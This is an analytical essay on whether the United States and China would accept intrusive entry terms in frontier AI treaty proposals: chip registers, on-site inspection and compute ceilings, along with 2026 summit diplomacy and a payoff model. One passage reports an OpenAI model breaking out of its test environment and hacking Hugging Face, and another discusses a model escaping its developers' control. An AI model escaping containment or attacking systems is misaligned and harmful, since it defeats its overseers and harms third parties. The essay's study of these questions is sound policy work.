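# Would major powers accept intrusive entry terms in a frontier AI treaty?

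## What would a state have to accept to join?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States build most of them, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Since 2024 several research and campaign groups have published blueprints for an international agreement to limit how far and how fast the technology advances. No government has adopted any of them. The groups' greatest fear is that artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task, will arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

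A limit of this kind works only if rivals can check that the others comply, and this checking is much of what makes the blueprints demanding. The entry terms would require a state to declare where its AI chips are, gather many of them into monitored buildings, let foreign inspectors in and keep its own companies below an agreed limit. People disagree about whether the United States and China would ever accept these terms, and the answer depends a good deal on the details.

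### Why the blueprints start with chips

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and gradually adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Both run on the same specialized chips, but frontier training needs thousands of chips exchanging data at very high speed, while inference can work with much slower connections. An inspector who limits the cabling between chips can therefore leave a data center able to serve customers but barely able to train models.

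The drafts use two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed equal to that of one NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision.

Data and algorithms matter to AI as much as computing power (compute), but governments have far less control over them. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a paper from the AI policy research center GovAI, gives four reasons for starting with compute. Large training sites draw so much electricity that outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so a government can deny someone access to them, which it can hardly do with a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. And very few firms can make them. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates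 about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines TSMC needs. China's own chip industry is a growing exception.

### The MIRI draft

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), which contains fifteen articles, with commentary and precedents from arms control. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose staff argue that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in human extinction.

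The draft's development ceiling is 10^24 FLOP. States would ban larger training runs, except for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues added it because 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Nobody can recall those models, but a state can still stop its companies from making large changes to them.

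The ceiling is lower than the amount of compute developers have already used to train models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for its openly released gpt-oss-120B. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A company that joined the frontier in 2023 would have to limit new training runs to less than a tenth the size of its first frontier run, though it could keep selling its existing models.

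Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because a fixed amount of compute yields more capability each year. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a 10^24 FLOP run two years from now would match a run nine times larger today. The draft also restricts research, because capabilities would keep rising under a compute cap if states left algorithms alone.

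A second limit applies to the chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, whether in one building or joined by a fast network, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many.

The number 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at 16-bit precision. The rate doubles at 8-bit precision, but real training runs reach at best about half of a chip's rated speed, which brings the figure back to 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, a small undeclared cluster could reach the approval threshold of 10^22 operations in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, but would need about two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24.

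At the same efficiency, 100 hidden H100s would exceed the ceiling in about four months and 1,000 in about twelve days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. A cluster of 100 to 1,000 chips could therefore break the treaty within months and might be small enough to hide. A declared data center with 100,000 H100s could exceed the ceiling in under three hours, so an annual visit would be of little use there.

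Each state would have only 120 days after the agreement enters into force to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where they exist. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the consent of an international technical body. Broken chips would count as working until that body certified their destruction.

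Under chip consolidation, as the drafters call this gathering-in, large data centers could stay where they are and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Scher and colleagues believe that governments could locate the big sites within days or weeks, but they admit that moving the chips could take longer because some states might first have to build room for them. Those states could struggle to meet a 120-day limit.

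States would also have to accept continuous on-site verification, which could involve resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, repeat runs of declared work, and devices that can disable chips remotely. If inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Sensitive facilities, such as military ones, might get lighter physical inspection.

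The terms are even stricter for training runs in the approval band. Before starting, the developer would submit all its code and training data, along with an estimate of the FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to consent in writing. An American university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would therefore need a Chinese official's signature, and vice versa. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away with them.

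A member would also allow monitoring of its chip factories and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites that another member finds suspicious. It would accept that other members may respond to a suspected superintelligence project with sanctions or, as a last resort, a cyber or military attack. It could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would spend those months helping the other members make sure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

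The United States and China would at least write the rules they lived under. At first, they alone would sit on the Executive Council, each with a veto. Russia, India and the European states would take on the same duties without a vote, unless the two founders admitted them to the council. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave open who else might join the council, and they expect states with large armies and economies to sign only if the terms suit their interests.

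### Plan A and A Narrow Path

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a rather different blueprint, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is a year-by-year scenario that the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A's treatment of chips resembles MIRI's. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers that the other side may audit. The planners expect to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the summary of a July 2026 podcast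 interview with Kokotajlo, puts the figure at about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute, all of it in large data centers that states could declare. Existing sites would need to be retrofitted with monitoring equipment. The same summary estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

Plan A differs from the MIRI draft in what would happen inside data centers. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that there would be two types of site. Inference data centers would serve customers in private, as they do today, with connections too slow for efficient training. In research and training data centers, monitors from the United States, China and perhaps countries such as Singapore and Switzerland would ensure that all activity was logged and published. Forethought's *Plan A's problem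 with dry tinder* describes an arrangement in which firms could still invent new algorithms but would have to make them public, and a consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use.

Both countries would raise the permitted level of capability together through the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as good as the best human experts. The pause would last until researchers had learned to make such systems reliably do what people intend, and it could go on indefinitely. As a fail-safe, if the deal broke down, either country could destroy the data centers built since it was made.

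The MIRI draft would require a state to forgo models larger than those it already has, but its companies could keep most of their secrets from everyone except inspectors. Plan A would let the state have AI capable of most human jobs in exchange for publishing how its companies make it. Publication would be a major sacrifice for the leading country because it would help the country behind it catch up.

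The campaign group ControlAI published an earlier blueprint, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. It relies mainly on licenses. National governments would first license large data centers and training runs and aim to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. A treaty would then create an international commission to set compute limits, and only a single jointly run laboratory would be allowed to exceed the highest limit.

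| | MIRI draft | Plan A | A Narrow Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in declared sites within 120 days | About 99% of compute declared, in licensed and audited data centers | National licenses for large data centers |
| Access | Continuous verification on site; US and Chinese inspectors approve runs above 10^22 FLOP | Foreign monitors at research sites; research made public | Oversight by an international commission |
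| Ceiling | 10^24 FLOP, below many existing models | Rises by agreement, then pauses at the level of top human experts | Compute limits that only a joint laboratory may exceed |

### What the planners concede

No state is offering to accept these terms today, and those proposing them know it. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist and that, as of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development. They also list the downsides of joining: giving up the American lead in AI and some useful technology, losses for industry and financial markets, and a risk that inspections leak secrets. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would accept these downsides.

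MIRI does not expect states to accept the whole package at once. In its proposed sequence, the two powers first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips at home. They then notify each other of major training runs. Next, they negotiate verifiable limits on training while testing verification methods together, and finally they turn those commitments into an international agreement. A government that would reject the full draft tomorrow might still take the first step, though it is harder to say whether it would ever take the last.

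The Plan A team doubts that its plan will happen, but accounts of its estimates differ. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critical essay by Friedman, reports that individual authors gave the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance. The summary from 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it". The looser wording may explain part of the gap, and the team may also have become more optimistic. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo has since raised his own estimate from 15 percent, the top of the lower range, to 18 percent, which falls only within the higher one, according to his interviewer at Lawfare.

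People who have spent a year on a plan have little reason to understate its chances, so I would treat 20 percent as closer to an upper bound than a midpoint. That is still far from a forecast that the powers are certain to refuse.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario should have had the United States regulate its own companies first, because China would be more likely to join a scheme already in operation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed in August with proposals for such regulation, beginning with a temporary pause. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, to 2027, so there may be less time than the scenario allows.

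### Four meanings of "infeasible"

Critics often call entry terms like these infeasible, by which they can mean at least four different things. Each objection requires different evidence, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

The simplest objection is that governments will not sign. A deal needs a bargaining range, a set of terms that every party prefers to having no deal, and there may not be one. Friedman argues that Plan A attracts Beijing with access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. A deal that protected the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. If he is right, better cameras in data centers will not help, because the dispute is over who gains from the deal.

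A US president might also sign a treaty and then be unable to get it approved or carried out at home. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress would have to pass laws and provide funding, and data center owners could sue. Scher and colleagues suggest that Washington could take control of chips through eminent domain and compensate the owners, which implies that the cost might be large. This is mainly an American problem, because China's leadership faces no comparable veto from its legislature.

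Another claim is that nobody could check compliance, and this is where the proposals depend most on the available technology. The MIRI draft calls for on-site inspectors partly because its drafters do not trust today's remote monitoring. Plan A depends on equipment that its supporters think would take another one to two years to be ready.

Finally, the deal might not last even if states sign, ratify and verify it. Friedman reports that Plan A's own analysis gives a roughly 48 percent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. Astral Codex Ten points to New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. Better algorithms would meanwhile let ever smaller hidden clusters do dangerous work. A government that expects the deal to fail has less reason to sign, since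 it would have published its research and admitted its rival's inspectors in return for only a few years of restraint.

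## What have Washington and Beijing said about binding limits and inspection?

American officials have rejected international control of AI outright. Chinese officials endorse governance through the United Nations, but they have not named a limit they would accept for China's own companies. Neither government appears to have said publicly whether it would let the other inspect its data centers, and there is no public sign that either has asked to.

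### The American position

On September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He was objecting to a global regulator, so his statement does not settle whether Washington would accept a deal in which two governments inspect each other's data centers without one. It does suggest that Washington would oppose parts of the MIRI draft, which would require an international technical body's consent before a state moved its chips.

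The day before, President Donald Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The system would use AI to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1975 treaty that has never had its own inspectors, but it would not verify limits on AI itself. The speech is still probably the closest Washington has come to an official proposal on AI and verification, and it suggests that Trump does not object to verification as such.

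A year later Trump took a much broader position. On September 24, 2026, the day he received Chinese President Xi Jinping at the White House, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). On October 2, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down appeals for joint safety work and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that in November he said he opposed and would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology.

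Kratsios's objection leaves room for a limit agreed between the United States and China, but Trump's does not, at least for now. Trump wants AI left where it is, so he will not sign a treaty that keeps new training runs smaller than those already completed.

His administration has still been willing to restrict particular models. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that the administration had recently pressed Anthropic, a leading American developer, to disable two of its newest models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Washington made that decision alone and could reverse it the same way. A treaty would give Beijing a say in such decisions, and the episode is not evidence that Trump would accept that.

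### The Chinese position

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. In it, Beijing calls for respect for national sovereignty, says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold others back. The initiative also supports talks within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI, but it does not cap training or provide for foreign inspectors. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

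According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), Washington sees no need for global controls, while Beijing does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries.

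That reading may be generous. Xi's call to keep AI under human control repeated one already in the 2023 initiative, and he attached no limit to it. Trump had claimed on the same day that leaving AI where it is was "China's position also", and nothing Xi said in public flatly contradicted him.

Beijing also gives up little by supporting UN oversight while Washington refuses it. Chinese officials can endorse an international institution without deciding whether its staff could enter a Chinese data center. If an American president accepted the idea, Chinese officials would have to decide, and they might be less open to inspection than their speeches suggest.

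The two principles Beijing repeats most often, sovereignty and the right to develop, would shape its answer. A ceiling that locked in the American lead would conflict with the right to develop. Equal duties for every country might satisfy that principle, but the MIRI draft would give China its veto through a two-member council, and China would then have to defend the kind of exclusive club it criticizes.

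Chinese commentators are suspicious of American motives too. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators argued in the summer that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July. They also expected further American curbs on Chinese AI. A government that held this view would ask whether any proposed limit was meant to stop China from catching up, though what state media say is not formal policy.

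### What the leaders agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. The first meeting, a state visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, produced little on AI that outsiders could identify. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says it helped make the approach to AI issues more pragmatic, within what the two sides called a constructive relationship of strategic stability. American analysts saw less progress. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) reports few major new deals of any kind and expects later meetings to manage tensions without resolving the core conflicts.

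Preparations for the second meeting were more specific. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept.

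It accepted within the week. After Xi's three-day visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The dialogue is therefore about AI in general, and its title does not mean that either government shares MIRI's fears.

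Some observers compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

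In a November 10 speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The arrangement included no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

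The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions again. Trump told NBC afterward that both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

Bessent described a more definite result the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major operation should be launched without a person involved. The pledge would go further than the one Xi made with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

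The Chinese account is vaguer. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xiong (2026) edited for Guangming Online, Xi called for more communication on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", as well as on farm products and energy. The report does not mention a military pledge.

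Chinese officials may have confirmed the pledge elsewhere, or may have considered it part of the general language on human control. But an American description of what Xi accepted is weak evidence until Beijing repeats it. There was a similar gap in May, when the White House announced that the leaders had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea, but Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

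| Meeting | Reported outcome on AI | Announced means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 13–15 | Discussion within a broader "strategic stability" framework | No specific AI commitment identified |
| Washington, September 24–26 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | None; each side decides what to report |
| Shenzhen, November 19 | Undefined "minimum guardrails" (Trump); human involvement in military decisions (Bessent) | None |

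### Could either side check any of this?

With the means announced so far, American officials could verify almost none of China's incident reporting. They would learn something useful if China told them that one of its models had escaped its developers' control, but if China said nothing, they could not tell whether there had been no incident or Beijing had concealed one. They would have to rely on their own intelligence services or the press, as they did before the channel existed.

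A government usually sends an alert because it wants the other side to know something, for example that a runaway program is not a deliberate cyberattack. Both sides benefit from an honest warning even if they distrust each other, which helps explain why they could agree on an alert system quickly. A limit on training is different because a government could gain by cheating, so its rival would want proof of compliance before giving anything up.

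Exchanging test methods lies somewhere between the two. American officials could read a Chinese testing manual and judge its quality, but the manual wouldn't show them whether a Chinese company had followed it before releasing a model. To check that, they would need test records, access to the model or someone present during testing. The dialogue could eventually include discussion of such access, but neither government has publicly proposed it.

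The pledge on military decisions is even harder to check, because an outsider watching a strike cannot see whether a person or a program approved it. The "minimum guardrails" have not been defined, so nobody can violate them yet.

Washington and Beijing have barely begun, measured against MIRI's proposed sequence. The September channel covers incidents, which a government may report only after something has gone wrong. It does not require either side to track its chips or disclose what its companies are about to train.

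### Britain's Manchester Compact

The most ambitious current proposal from a head of government comes from Britain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a push for global AI rules in a UN speech in September 2026. He plans to pursue them through the G20, the group of major economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) describes Trump as rejecting such rules.

On November 30, Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact". It would call for human intervention in AI systems, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The first two overlap with what Trump and Xi have already discussed. Independent checks come closer to the blueprints' entry terms, but how close depends on who does the checking. A British or American institute that tests its own country's models is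 independent of the developer, but it would not reassure Beijing as a Chinese or international inspector might.

Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have given a prominent public response by December 5, but five days is too short to treat silence as refusal. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block any text it disliked. The G20 also has no inspectors, so even a text that everyone supported would probably be a statement of principles. Burnham might get both powers to sign a sentence about human control, since Xi and Bessent already talk about it, but that would be little evidence of whether either would admit inspectors.

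### How much does the public refusal prove?

Washington has clearly rejected central control by an international body. Trump has also spoken against strong limits of any kind, which would include a bilateral ceiling. Much less is on record about reciprocal inspection, in which American officials would visit Chinese data centers and Chinese officials would visit American ones. Kratsios did not discuss such inspection in his speech, so citing the speech as a refusal would be wrong.

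The lack of a refusal isn't a sign of interest either. A government accepts foreign inspectors so that it can verify something it wants from the other side, usually a limit. As long as Trump wants no limit, he has little reason to let Chinese officials into American data centers. Inspection may not have come up because he did not want a limit in the first place.

Washington's November chip restrictions cover overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne, and Bessent described the American lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. A treaty based on declared chips would require Beijing to give a register of its chips to the government trying to restrict its supply. The register would show how far the restrictions were working and where chips had evaded them. Beijing could reasonably demand that the controls be part of the deal, but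 in September Washington kept them out of even a modest proposal for an alert system.

Governments often refuse in public what they later accept. For decades Soviet leaders treated on-site inspection as a license to spy, but in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev signed a missile treaty that allowed American inspectors onto Soviet bases. Trump's statements have shifted faster, within two months. On September 24 he wrote that he wanted AI left exactly where it was, and about two days later the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel. On October 2 the press reported that he had rejected joint work on AI safety. By November 19 he favored minimum guardrails.

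Any one of his remarks is therefore weak evidence. None of these changes required either country to give up a chip, delay a training run or open a building to inspectors. They are decent evidence that the two governments will keep talking and may add further channels, but they provide very little evidence about whether either would accept the terms in the blueprints, which would require much larger concessions.

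### What analysts expect

Most analysts who commented on the 2026 meetings doubted that the two leaders would slow AI down. Before the September summit, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* (Mathis, 2026) found observers skeptical that either government could find the will to rein in the technology, partly because the two worry about different things. *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press report, said each country saw the other as the problem. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) drew a similarly pessimistic conclusion from the year's multilateral meetings. After Shenzhen, analysts interviewed for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) thought that new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington would test even the existing détente.

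Others thought a narrow agreement was possible. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises against counting the two leaders out. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected them to try to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model. That goal is modest, but no government can cap or license frontier models without such a definition. Analysts in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the new AI channel might matter more in the long run than the tariff truce. Analysts cited by CBS News valued the working groups, which could help keep disputes from escalating.

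The pessimists and optimists disagree less than they seem to, because the pessimists are mostly discussing a slowdown and the optimists mostly communication and shared definitions. Events through November fit both views, and the hopeful commentary gives little reason to expect Washington and Beijing to accept the full set of entry terms.

It is also commentary on two particular leaders, Trump and Xi. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a successor might see the matter differently. But if the AI Futures Project's forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 is even roughly right, Trump and Xi are the leaders whose consent matters.

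The two governments are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade is likely to dominate, since the tariff cuts and the truce remain unsettled. Publishing a threshold for incident alerts, or stating the same definition of "minimum guardrails", would be a small step, but it would give each side something specific to hold the other to.

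## Would either power accept a ceiling on AI development?

Trump and Xi have shown no wish for a ceiling, but one might still serve their countries' interests. The main doubt is about relative power, because a ceiling would stop the leading country from extending its lead, while a deal that protected the lead would require the other country to agree to stay behind. The leader would probably be harder to persuade, though the follower would be nearly as hard if it expected to win anyway.

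### What each side would give up

Scher and colleagues admit that the MIRI draft would cede the American lead. The loss would be gradual, because American companies would keep the better products for some time. But they would give up the chance to improve those products, and a government that expects AI to keep improving would value the lead mostly for that chance.

The United States would lose more by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses a mathematical model of a pause between the two countries, gives a longer estimate. In its main case, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion, the spread of ideas and methods from the leader. The follower has less to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader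 that has halted. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would need 4.4 months.

Compute therefore protects a leader that slows down, and Plan A's terms on compute matter a good deal to Washington. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but not its lead in compute. He called giving up the algorithmic lead a serious concession to China and one reason Beijing might accept. But by Forethought's account of the plan, the American lead in compute would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one. The United States would go from 80 percent of the world's AI compute before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, and China from 8 percent to 20 percent.

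The same problem would arise with economic growth. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if AI let the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the United States would pull ahead by a factor of nine within ten years and could easily crush its rival. The planners would confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor, with a limit of one doubling a year. After agreeing on a ceiling for AI, the two governments might therefore also have to agree on one for economic growth.

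Friedman's other objection is that Beijing would see terms that preserved the American lead as containment. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports a similar view from a commentator called Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality in AI but not a treaty that enshrined American superiority. Zvi concludes that if Yishan is right, there is probably no deal both sides would accept, because even a wise American government could not grant equality without getting a lot in return.

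Zvi still thinks a deal is possible. Peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until the day of signing, and rivals tend to reach agreement when both have much to gain. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people forget the treaties that rivals never reached.

How much a government would lose by accepting a ceiling also depends on what it thinks it is competing for. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writes that the Trump administration, which subtitled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", sees AI as a race that someone can win. Xi has told officials to take the lead and gain advantages in AI, but Werbach finds less interest among leading Chinese developers in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. A government that thinks the race can be won has more to lose by stopping just short of winning,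 while one that wants AI mainly for industry might mind a ceiling less, provided it could still use the technology widely.

### Does China need a deal?

The Plan A team expects China to agree partly because it is losing the AI race. Astral Codex Ten says an enforced tie would be in China's favor. The LessWrong essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* disputes this. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and lists industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and power plants. It argues that a rising and confident country is unlikely to decide within a few years that only one of the most invasive deals in history can save it.

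Plan A's argument works only if China fails to catch up, AI then advances so fast that a lead of a few months becomes lasting dominance, and Chinese leaders foresee this in time. The critic is unsure about all three.

Kokotajlo conceded much of this in his reply to the essay. He agreed that his team's explanation of why China would want a deal is much weaker if China catches up or does not realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he argued, and the critic accepted, that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind generally has more to gain.

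A deal requires both powers to want one at the same time. If China overtook the United States, Washington might become willing just as Beijing became reluctant. The hopeful case is a close race in which each side doubts that it will win. If both were confident of winning, a close race could be worse for a deal than a race with an obvious loser.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders currently probably do not take loss of control very seriously and think time is on their side, and that they are unlikely to want a deal while they hold both views. He thinks they may eventually conclude that American compute will keep them behind. He said the United States was probably the less likely of the two countries to end up wanting a deal, though he was not very confident.

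Friedman objects that this treats Beijing's position as a lack of information. Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI developed under foreign monitoring, because the Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its own security. There is a little evidence for his point from the United States too. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's first scenario. The administration he serves in still opposes a ceiling. One official's reading proves little, but it suggests that knowing the argument is not enough to win support for a ceiling.

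The two countries also have no agreed measure of who is ahead, or by how much. In September 2026, *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reported that China was rapidly closing the gap. Later that month, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) gave the usual Western estimate of an American lead of around six months. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months.

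Part of the disagreement comes from changes in the tests. In late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis added harder reasoning, scientific research and real software engineering to its index. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, now scores 47 against the leader's 65, or 28 percent lower, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), an essay by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng on why American models have pulled ahead again. It ranks twelfth on the new index, down from fourth on the old one. Officials in Beijing could cite October's 3 percent gap or December's ranking, depending on whether they wanted to believe China was about to draw level or feared it was not.

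The essay also suggests how Chinese opinion could move in the direction Kokotajlo expects. 祁 argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, may be an important new reason for the American lead. A Chinese leadership that shared this view would have reason to doubt that delay favoured it, though it might also respond by spending more on chips.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much these beliefs matter. Suppose that winning the race to superintelligence is worth 100 to a country, losing it is worth 20, and a shared ceiling is worth 55 to each country. A catastrophe is worth −100 to both. The leader would win the race with probability 0.8, and racing would end in catastrophe with probability *p*.

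Without a catastrophe, the leader can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 from racing, and the follower 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, racing is worth 84(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 84 − 184*p*, to the leader and 36 − 136*p* to the follower.

The follower prefers the ceiling at any *p*, because its payoff of 55 is higher than any it could get from racing. The leader prefers the ceiling only when its payoff from racing, 84 − 184*p*, is less than 55, which requires *p* to be above about 16 percent. If inspections reduce each side's payoff under the ceiling to 45, for example by leaking secrets, the leader's threshold rises to about 21 percent, but the follower still accepts at any *p*.

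Changing one assumption at a time gives the following thresholds.

| Assumption (illustrative) | Leader accepts if *p* exceeds | Follower accepts if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 16% | Accepts at any *p* |
| Inspection costs each side 10 | 21% | Accepts at any *p* |
| Ceiling worth 70 to the leader, 40 to the follower | 8% | Accepts at any *p* |
| Follower thinks it has a 60% chance of winning | 16% | 8% |
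| Ceiling itself carries a 15% risk of catastrophe | 28% | 3% |
| Catastrophe is worth −500 | 5% | Accepts at any *p* |

The third row shows the kind of deal that Friedman says Beijing would call containment. The follower in the example accepts it because 40 is better than 36. If Yishan is right that China would refuse, either China rates its chances higher than 20 percent or it counts formal inferiority as a loss that the example leaves out. Side payments could also change these values.

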